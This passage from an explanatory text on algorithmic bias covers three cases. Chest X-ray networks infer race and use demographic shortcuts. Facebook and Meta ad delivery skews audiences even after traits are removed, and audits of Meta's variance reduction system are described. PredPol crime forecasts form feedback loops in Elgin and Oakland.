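| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
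| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The networks also inferred race well from X-rays that showed no disease (AUC 0.94 for MIMIC-CXR) and among patients of similar body-mass index (0.92 to 0.99). Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95, though some bone may have remained visible.

Damaging the images didn't remove the signal either. Blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, both well above chance. After a filter removed broad shapes and kept fine texture, the networks still predicted race accurately, even though the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise the pictures as X-rays. In most cases, one-ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone and from everything except the lungs, though less accurately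 than from the full image.

These tests rule out body size, recorded disease or any single region of the image as the whole explanation. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of many weak signals could still explain the networks' accuracy. Disease may also matter more than the table suggests. When the researchers trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images chosen so that the groups had the same mix of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75, although part of the fall may be due to the smaller number of images left after balancing.

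### Anatomy, equipment or processing

An X-ray depends on how hospital staff take it as well as on the patient's body. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, while other patients stand with their backs to the machine. If one group is X-rayed in bed more often, the view is a clue to race even within a single hospital. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that settings of this kind affect race prediction. Gichoya and colleagues had shown that software can predict race even when all the images come from the same equipment or the same site, but the views in those images may still differ between groups.

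*RadDiff* (2026) compares the X-rays that a network most confidently classified as coming from white or Asian patients, and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences. Comparing only the most confident cases can suggest causes but can't measure how much each contributes.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that networks could predict race from cardiac MRI scans even after researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. The most informative areas included fat under the skin and image artefacts, so the networks seem to use information partly from the body and partly from the scanning process. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well at other institutions,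 but predicted race less accurately and much less reliably. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Cropping a scan might remove some of the racial signal if part of it lies outside the organ of interest. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, froze them, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from what the networks had learned. The AUC was 0.64, far below the figures for networks trained to recognise race. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs made no difference within MIMIC-CXR, but on CheXpert it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it further, to 0.57, but also reduced the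 AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Adjusting the contrast had no clear effect. Cropping is unlikely to remove the signal completely, because even the number of pixels of each shade of grey, regardless of position, predicts race better than chance.

### How a diagnosis comes to depend on a trait

Shortcut learning occurs when a network trained to detect a disease bases its predictions on a pattern that correlates with the label in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. In a scan, that pattern can reflect the patient's race or age.

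Suppose a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 40% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, whatever their age. At one hospital, 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients have the disease. Among patients with the shadow, 63% of the older ones and 31% of the younger ones have the disease. A network that can recognise age from the image learns both figures. With a cut-off of 50%, it detects 40% of the older patients who have the disease and none of the younger ones. Using age makes the network more accurate overall at this hospital, but creates a 40-point gap between the two groups' true-positive rates. If the network is then used at a hospital where 30% of younger patients have the disease, it will still estimate a 31% risk for a younger patient with the shadow, instead of the correct 63%.

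Age is a real risk factor for many diseases, so using it isn't always a mistake. But in the example, the network harms patients it wrongly declares healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that real chest X-ray models missed disease more often in patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

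Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined whether shortcuts cause these gaps. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. To measure how strongly each network encoded a trait, they froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age group, sex, race, or sex and race together from its internal representation. They compared how often each network missed disease in two groups, such as Black and white patients, or patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

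The gaps reached 30 points for age. Networks that encoded a trait more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding of age and the age gap was 0.82 for recognising healthy X-rays. The equivalent correlation was 0.71 for race when detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when detecting a collapsed lung. Such correlations would be expected if the networks used the traits as shortcuts, but they don't prove it, because the training choices that strengthen encoding could also widen gaps in some other way.

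### Corrections that worked at one hospital

Yang and colleagues tried several corrections during training. One showed the network each group equally often. Another, GroupDRO, gave extra weight to whichever group the network was doing worst on. Two others, including DANN, used an adversary to discourage the network from encoding the trait, much like the adversarial training on tweets.

These methods often worked on new patients from MIMIC-CXR. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap with a similar overall AUC. Equal sampling helped only in some cases. Results were comparable for eye images, where the age gap was 43 points, and for skin images, where the gaps were under 2 points to begin with.

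The corrections had a drawback that the AUC doesn't measure. For recognising healthy X-rays, the networks with the smallest gaps in error rates tended to have the largest gaps in calibration. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The same conflict between measures arose with the COMPAS reoffending score.

### Why the gains did not travel

Yang and colleagues next tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed accurately in Boston generally did so elsewhere too, but a small fairness gap in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap at the other sites.

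For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between each network's gap in Boston and its gap on the outside data was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, so the fairer networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, five had a negative correlation and three more had a positive one below 0.5. The evidence on race is narrower than that on age and sex, because CheXpert was the only outside collection that recorded race.

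When a model is used at a new hospital, the gap between two groups' error rates changes unless both rates change by the same amount. One network trained on CheXpert wrongly declared sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Researchers can't tell from the training hospital's data how large such changes will be, because they depend on the new hospital's patients, diseases, equipment and record-keeping, all of which differed between the two collections.

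A developer with data from only one hospital can choose a network by how little it encodes the trait or by how small its gap between groups is at that hospital. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and trait, the first method produced smaller gaps at new sites. DANN, which reduces encoding, also did best on average among the training methods. This is probably because a network's errors can happen to balance at the original hospital, while a network with less information about the trait is less affected when the patients change. Choosing a network this way makes smaller gaps more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the research, advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. Yang and colleagues also want hospitals to keep monitoring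 each group's results after deployment, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require testing at outside hospitals.

### When encoding does not explain the gap

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and add a small classifier for each diagnosis. Foundation models also encode demographic traits. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that, on 480 chest X-rays, one such model encoded the patients' sex, age and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists could judge them.

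Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether diagnoses depend on this information. They removed the linearly readable information about a trait from each foundation model's output, retrained the diagnostic classifier, and measured how much its AUC fell. Across six models, a linear classifier could tell Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Sex was easier to identify (0.94), and removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to identify than either (0.77), but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, because it is closely related to the findings that the classifiers had to detect.

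Removing race also barely narrowed the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, since a few groups were small and the groups' average AUCs were nearly equal. The removal was incomplete, because a neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91.

Another reason to be careful with this result is that a test based on AUC within groups can't detect a uniform shift in one group's scores. If a classifier uses race to raise every score in a group by the same amount, the order of patients within that group stays the same, and so does the group's AUC, but more of its patients cross the cut-off. Most of the racial difference seems to lie in such shifts.

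*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared racial groups within each of two hospitals' datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, using 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine public models. It found no significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but the false-alarm rate differed significantly between groups for 107 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 54 in CheXpert. The typical difference between the highest and lowest groups was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical classifier had a false-alarm rate of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, but it detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients.

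The racial difference in false alarms was about as large when Lotfinia and colleagues used a network with random, untrained settings, so the difference doesn't require a foundation model that has learned to recognise race. Training on equal numbers of images from each racial group didn't remove it. Differences in age and in how staff took the X-rays explain part of it, but it remained significant for 88 classifiers when the researchers compared patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same view. Earlier studies suggested that the racial gap in missed disease tends to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. When Yang and colleagues balanced their test data by age, race and disease, some gaps shrank but others remained.

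### Testing whether a model uses the trait

As with the biographies, erasing a trait and measuring the gap again can show whether a model uses that trait. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to remove linear information about sex, race and age together from two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, and retrained the classifiers on CheXpert. The table shows how much more often the classifiers labeled sick patients healthy in each group than in the largest group for that trait.

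| Model and group | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| RAD-DINO, under 40 | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| BiomedCLIP, Black patients | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
| RAD-DINO, Black patients | 10.6 points | 9.6 points |

The age gaps shrank in every repetition of the BiomedCLIP experiment, so the classifiers probably used demographic information when they misjudged younger patients. The change for Black patients on BiomedCLIP could be due to chance, and there was hardly any change on RAD-DINO. Because the researchers erased three traits at once and repeated the experiment only three times, they can't say which trait mattered. On BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over also went from 2.7 points below the comparison group to 3.5 points above it after erasure.

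Shortcut testing checks whether a network relies on a trait such as race to predict disease. The developer trains several versions of the network to predict both the disease and the trait, making the trait count for more in some versions than in others, so that they encode it to different degrees. If the gap in error rates between groups grows and shrinks with the strength of the encoding, the network is probably using the trait as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, the developer should look for another cause, such as labels that miss more disease in one group or a cut-off that doesn't suit every kind of image.

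Lotter reduced the racial gap in missed disease by setting separate cut-offs for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. A hospital can apply these cut-offs without knowing a patient's race, and changing a cut-off is much easier than changing a network.

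## Facebook's advertising after sex, age and postcode were removed

A hospital can retrain its own diagnostic software to find out whether it relies on race. Outsiders can't retrain the software that chooses who sees an ad on Facebook, but they can buy ads and record who receives them. Researchers have used this method since 2019 to test the system as Facebook removed protected traits from parts of it to settle lawsuits.

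### How an ad finds its viewers

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on Facebook into two stages. The first is targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may see the ad. Advertisers can select users by more than 1,000 attributes, or upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers that Facebook matches to its users. From such a list, Facebook can build a Lookalike Audience, a larger group of users who share "common qualities" with the people on it. An employer could upload its staff's email addresses to find similar people.

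The second stage is delivery. Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads whose audiences include that user. The ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

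The bid is the amount offered for a result such as a click. Advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bidding to Facebook. The estimated action rate, or predicted engagement, is Facebook's estimate of the probability that a particular user will click. The quality score rates the ad's content.

Suppose an employer bids $2 a click, and the software predicts that 3% of one set of users and 1% of another will click. Ignoring the quality score, Facebook would value the ad at 6 cents in auctions for the first set and 2 cents in auctions for the second. If the best rival ad is worth 4 cents in both, only the first set sees the job ad. If that set consists mostly of men, the employer has advertised mainly to men without choosing to.

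### The blind version of the lookalike tool

In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook in March 2018. The company settled a year later and stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode.

Facebook also agreed to change the lookalike tool for these ads, and called the new version Special Ad Audiences. The tool could still use a user's country, region, profession and field of study. The settlement barred it from using age, sex, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and the profile field "interested in". Facebook said the tool would look for similarities in online behaviour instead. Online behaviour can also reveal sex, as the browsing-history example showed, so the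 tool still had many possible proxies.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made a difference. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina to make lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of sexes, ages or races. They gave each list to both tools and asked each tool for an audience equal to 1% of the US population. They then ran the same plain ad for Google's search engine to both audiences to compare them by sex and age. They could do this because Facebook didn't check whether an ad labelled as housing, employment or credit really was one.

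When the list contained only women, the ad reached an audience that was 96.1% female with the ordinary tool and 91.2% female with the tool that didn't use sex, age or postcode. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% male, respectively. With a list of 18- to 24-year-olds, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22.

Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They uploaded much larger lists of Black and white voters from North Carolina. They then excluded the voters on each list from an audience and checked how far Facebook's estimate of the audience's size fell. From this drop, they worked out what share of the listed voters the audience had contained.

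| Voters on the original list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

By these figures, the blind tool was, if anything, more skewed than the ordinary one. Given a list of Black voters, it included Black voters at about five times the rate of white voters, compared with just under four times for the ordinary tool. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the blind tool was slightly less skewed than the ordinary one. Most people in these audiences weren't in the voter lists, so the test suggests, but doesn't prove, that the whole audience was racially skewed. Because the test uses Facebook's estimates of who could see an ad, it avoids any skew added by the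 ad auction, which could have affected the results for sex and age.

Deleting the traits had so little effect because the tool's task was to find people who resemble those on a list. If everyone on the list is a woman, any sign that a user is a woman is also a sign that she resembles the list, so proxies for sex help the software make its predictions. This can happen even if the list contains no errors. Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they don't think Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement.

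To test a more realistic list than one made up entirely of one sex, the researchers imagined that Facebook wanted to recruit people similar to its own staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, more than 12 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they showed a job ad to the resulting Special Ad Audience, 88% of the viewers were men, and 48% were men aged 25 to 34. For an audience built from random phone numbers, the figures were 54% and 15%. An employer who trusted the tool to avoid discrimination because it didn't use sex or age would still have advertised mostly to young men.

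### When the advertiser targets everyone alike

The settlement changed how advertisers could target ads, but Facebook's auction can still show an ad to some groups more than others. Ali and colleagues isolated the auction's effect by running ads at the same time, with the same budget and equivalent target audiences, and changing only the ads' content. On average, more than 75% of the people who saw a bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw a cosmetics ad were women.

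The researchers then rebuilt the two ads piece by piece. With only a web link and a blank picture, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. Adding text or a headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored almost all of the skew. In another test, they ran both ads for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

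This suggested that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures itself, before users had reacted to them. To check, the researchers took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made them 98% transparent. A person saw only a white square, but the image file still contained the picture. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones, much the same as for the visible versions. Since viewers couldn't tell the squares apart, their reactions can't explain the difference.

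Facebook also showed job ads to different groups of people depending on the occupation. The researchers advertised 11 occupations, with five different pictures for each. To measure race, they built an audience from white voters in some parts of North Carolina and Black voters in others, so that Facebook's reports on where people saw an ad also indicated their race. In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, depending on the property.

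Facebook's delivery of job ads was still skewed by sex after the 2019 settlement. Sapiezynski and colleagues sent two job ads to the same Special Ad Audience, which was built from random phone numbers. The people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs were 66% men. These were the researchers' own ads, and other employers' ads for the same jobs might reach different people. Ali and colleagues point out that limits on targeting could increase the influence of delivery, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice of who sees an ad to the auction.

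### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker had earlier run ads promoting science and technology careers and found that more men than women saw them. Predicted engagement seemed an unlikely cause, because women clicked on the ads more often than men did. Lambrecht and Tucker proposed instead that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them, so an ad with a modest bid loses more of the auctions for women. Ali and colleagues test this explanation.

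Suppose everyone is 2% likely to click on a job ad, but the best rival ad is worth 3 cents in auctions for men and 5 cents in auctions for women. If the employer bids $2 a click, the job ad is worth 4 cents (2% of $2) and reaches only men. At $3 a click, it is worth 6 cents and reaches both. Removing sex from the prediction of clicks would change nothing, because the prediction is already the same for everyone. At the lower bid, women don't see the job ad because other advertisers will pay more to reach them, perhaps to sell something unrelated to jobs.

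Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. Among all US users, the correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88, so price affects who sees an ad. But price can't explain why the ads for lumber and supermarket jobs reached such different people, since those ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and against the same competitors. The two mechanisms work together, and either can skew the audience of an ad that the advertiser left open to everyone.

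### How clicks change later delivery

Facebook's predictions also change as users respond to ads. This is continued learning, the updating of a model after its release. It can create a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

Suppose men and women are equally likely, at 2%, to click on a new job ad. Facebook shows it to 100 of each, and by chance three men and one woman click. If the software relied on these results alone, it would predict that 3% of men and 1% of women would click. At $2 a click, the ad would be worth 6 cents in auctions for men and 2 cents in auctions for women. If a rival ad were worth 3 cents in both, the job ad would reach only men. As more men saw it, the estimate for them would fall towards the true 2%, but the ad would still win at 4 cents. The estimate for women would stay at 1% because no more women would see the ad. With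 accurate predictions, the ad would have reached both men and women.

A real system has far more data than this and probably tries ads on new users occasionally, so chance errors may not last. But a real difference in early clicks could have a similar effect, and the software could learn it through proxies without receiving a user's sex.

The skew that Ali and colleagues measured was there from the start of each ad's run, so early clicks can't be its main cause. The software was evidently already predicting who would respond, probably from responses to earlier ads, since platforms use records of past engagement to steer new ones. If so, the important feedback loop runs from one ad to the next. A woman who rarely saw lumber jobs had few chances to click on them, so the record would make her look uninterested in the next one. Nobody outside Facebook has measured how much of the skew arises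 this way.

### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, as Facebook's owner was by then called, over housing ads. According to the Justice Department's web page *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who received housing ads relied partly on traits protected by the Fair Housing Act. If that is right, delivery was never blind in the way that Special Ad Audiences were, and the skew in job and housing ads doesn't show what a blind delivery system would do.

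Meta denied wrongdoing, Reuters (2022) reported, but settled and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the largest the law allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. The company chose to drop the tool for job and credit ads as well, Cormican (2022) explained in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* on Meta's developer blog.

The settlement required Meta to measure who saw housing ads and correct the result, rather than replace the tool with one that ignored more traits. Meta launched the variance reduction system for this purpose in January 2023 and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

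The system compares two sets of figures for each ad. The first is each group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that people in the ad's target audience saw in the previous 30 days. The second is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |share of all ad views − share of this ad's views|

If men and women each account for half of all ad views, but men account for 40% of one ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Roughly a tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to remove the difference. The target is each group's share of all ad views, which may not be an equal split. If women make up half of an audience but account for only 45% of its ad views, an ad that gives them 45% of its views has a variance of zero.

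Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surname and postcode, as many lenders do. When an ad drifts from its target, the system raises or lowers the bid in particular auctions. The software that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the person viewing the page, but not that person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance.

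That summary can only help if it carries some information about sex and race. So the correction seems to depend on the same kind of proxies that kept the lookalike tool biased after Facebook removed sex, age and postcode from it. But Meta now has measurements of the outcome by group, and uses the proxies to bring that outcome closer to a target.

### What the compliance reports cover

The settlement's compliance terms require only a certain share of Meta's housing ads to have a variance of at most 10%, and a smaller share to have a variance of at most 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024, when Meta met every requirement.

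| Trait and maximum variance | Required, ads with 300 or more views | Achieved | Required, ads with over 1,000 views | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used totals that Meta supplied, so the match offers limited reassurance. Meta also proposed the firm, with the government's consent, and pays for its work. Guidehouse ran further checks on artificial data and found that the results depended on how certain an estimate of race had to be before Meta counted it, but it judged Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

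Imana and colleagues criticize the terms themselves for counting views rather than people. In their example, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The terms also count every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political ads, for which Meta publishes data, they found that a few large ads received most of the views. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of such ads, as the 10% target for race would permit, 79% of views would go uncorrected.

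They don't show that Meta does this. In the Guidehouse figures, ads with over 1,000 views did better than the wider group, but 1,000 views is few for a large campaign, so those figures don't rule it out.

### Testing the system with real ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads, 18 to measure race and 18 to measure sex, with a budget of $20 an ad. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were really for other things, including golf, a hair product, universities and insurance.

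In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them it fell below 5%. The variance for sex had less room to improve, because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's targets, so they estimated them by averaging the results of their own ads that ran with the system on. Those ads look close to the target partly because they were used to calculate it. But six very different ads all reached audiences within 10 points of the same racial mix when the system was on, and none did when it was off, so the system clearly changed who saw them.

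With the system on, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Advertisers pay this extra cost and never learn how the system changed their bids. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

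The voluntary extension to jobs and credit seemed much weaker. Without the system, the hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. Labelling it as housing reduced that share to about 43% or 44%, but labelling it as employment or credit left it at 55% to 60%. This evidence comes from one ad shown to three audiences, but it is consistent with the settlement, which sets no targets for jobs or credit. Meta hasn't published its own targets for them.

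Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing each $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The extra cost of Meta's system therefore comes from its design, and a fairer audience doesn't have to be smaller. But to split the budget, someone has to know or estimate each person's sex and race and target ads accordingly. Many advertisers lack that information, so the researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets for them, using the estimates it already makes.

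### Oversight to June 2026 and a new lawsuit

Court oversight of Meta's housing ads was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). Little has been published about the later part of that period. Guidehouse issued its fifth report in October 2024 and updated it that December. In January 2026, the Justice Department's compliance page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), still had a date from a year earlier. It is unclear whether the court extended its oversight, or whether Meta has kept the variance reduction system running since the scheduled period ended.

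The limits on targeting were still in place in June 2026. For housing, job and financial ads, Meta generally fixed the age range at 18 to 65+ and set the audience to all genders, according to its developer guide *Ads and Commerce*.

Education falls outside both settlements. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found evidence of racial bias in how Meta delivered ads for universities. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in Washington, DC. It alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users and public universities' ads towards white users, in breach of the city's human rights and consumer protection laws. On July 24, 2025, the court refused Meta's request to dismiss the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit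 Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The ruling didn't decide whether the allegations are true.

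## Predictive policing and data made by earlier patrols

Police records have a gap like the one in Facebook's click data, because officers can't discover a crime on a street they don't patrol. Some police forces use software that forecasts crime from those records, and they use the forecasts to help decide where to send officers next.

### How PredPol forecast crime

PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. It became the most widely used software of its kind in the United States, according to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. The company that sold it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

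For each police shift, the software marked boxes on a map, 500 feet by 500 feet, where it predicted that crime was most likely. The company advised officers to spend their free time in the boxes. Its algorithm came from a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the predicted rate of incidents in a box at time t as

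λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents in the box, at times tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further incidents that one incident sets off, and ω controls how quickly its effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today adds 0.03 incidents a day to the forecast for its box, and that addition halves about every seven days.

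PredPol used only the type, place and time of past incidents, so it was a blind model. The company said that leaving out demographic information "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. But place is a strong proxy for race in a segregated city. PredPol couldn't leave out place the way a lender can leave out postcodes, because its task was to rank places.

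The software also learned from recorded incidents, which are not the same as crimes. Ensign and colleagues divide them into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers find themselves. Which incidents are reported depends on who calls the police. PredPol influenced where officers went, and therefore which incidents they discovered.

### Where the predictions fell

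Outsiders had no way to examine PredPol's predictions until reporters found 7.4 million of them on an unsecured server. In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), they analysed 5.9 million predictions PredPol made for 38 US law enforcement agencies over nearly three years. PredPol was more likely to predict crime in neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and fewer white ones. It also made more predictions for poorer neighbourhoods than for richer ones. Many of the whiter and richer areas went years without a prediction, while a few neighbourhoods had more than 11,000.

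In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex in a neighbourhood where the Black share of the population was six times the city average. It made 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. Police had made 121 arrests at the complex in just under three years, some of them of people who trespassed after the complex had banned them. The city's deputy police chief said the algorithm used these incidents along with emergency calls, so its data mixed incidents that police had found themselves with those the public had reported.

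The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the predictions mirrored crimes reported by victims. But according to US government surveys cited by The Markup, the police heard about 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims were less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. These differences in reporting create a form of label bias that would exist even if the data included no crimes discovered by patrols.

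A 12% difference in reporting could lead to a contrast as large as the one in Elgin, because the software marked only the boxes with the highest predicted rates. A small difference in the record could therefore decide which neighbourhood got the predictions day after day. Some of the contrast may also reflect real differences in crime. The Markup's data can't separate these causes, because nobody has counted the crimes that the police never recorded.

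It is also unclear how closely officers followed the predictions. In the 11 cities that supplied arrest records, areas with many predictions tended to have high overall arrest rates, which suggests PredPol mostly recommended places where the police already went.

PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity in a 2018 paper, which calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods up to 400% more than white ones. They devised a version that spread its predictions more evenly, but it matched later crime reports less well. MacDonald said the company didn't adopt it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That may be true, but later crime reports can't confirm or refute it if they have the same flaws as the earlier ones. The same problem arose when the makers of the hospital score checked it against cost.

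### Drug crime in Oakland

To find out whether a police record is skewed, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, built one for drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a 2011 national health survey that asks about drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. They then estimated the number of drug users in each square on a map of the city.

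The estimated drug users were spread across Oakland, roughly in line with where people live. Recorded drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each square. It mostly chose places already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Yet estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. It was slightly higher among white people, at just over 15%, according to an account by the American Mathematical Society.

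Lum and Isaac first assumed that extra patrols wouldn't change how much crime the police find. They then increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and fed the additional crimes back into it. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20% was an assumption, the result shows how the algorithm responds to extra discoveries but doesn't measure how many real patrols make.

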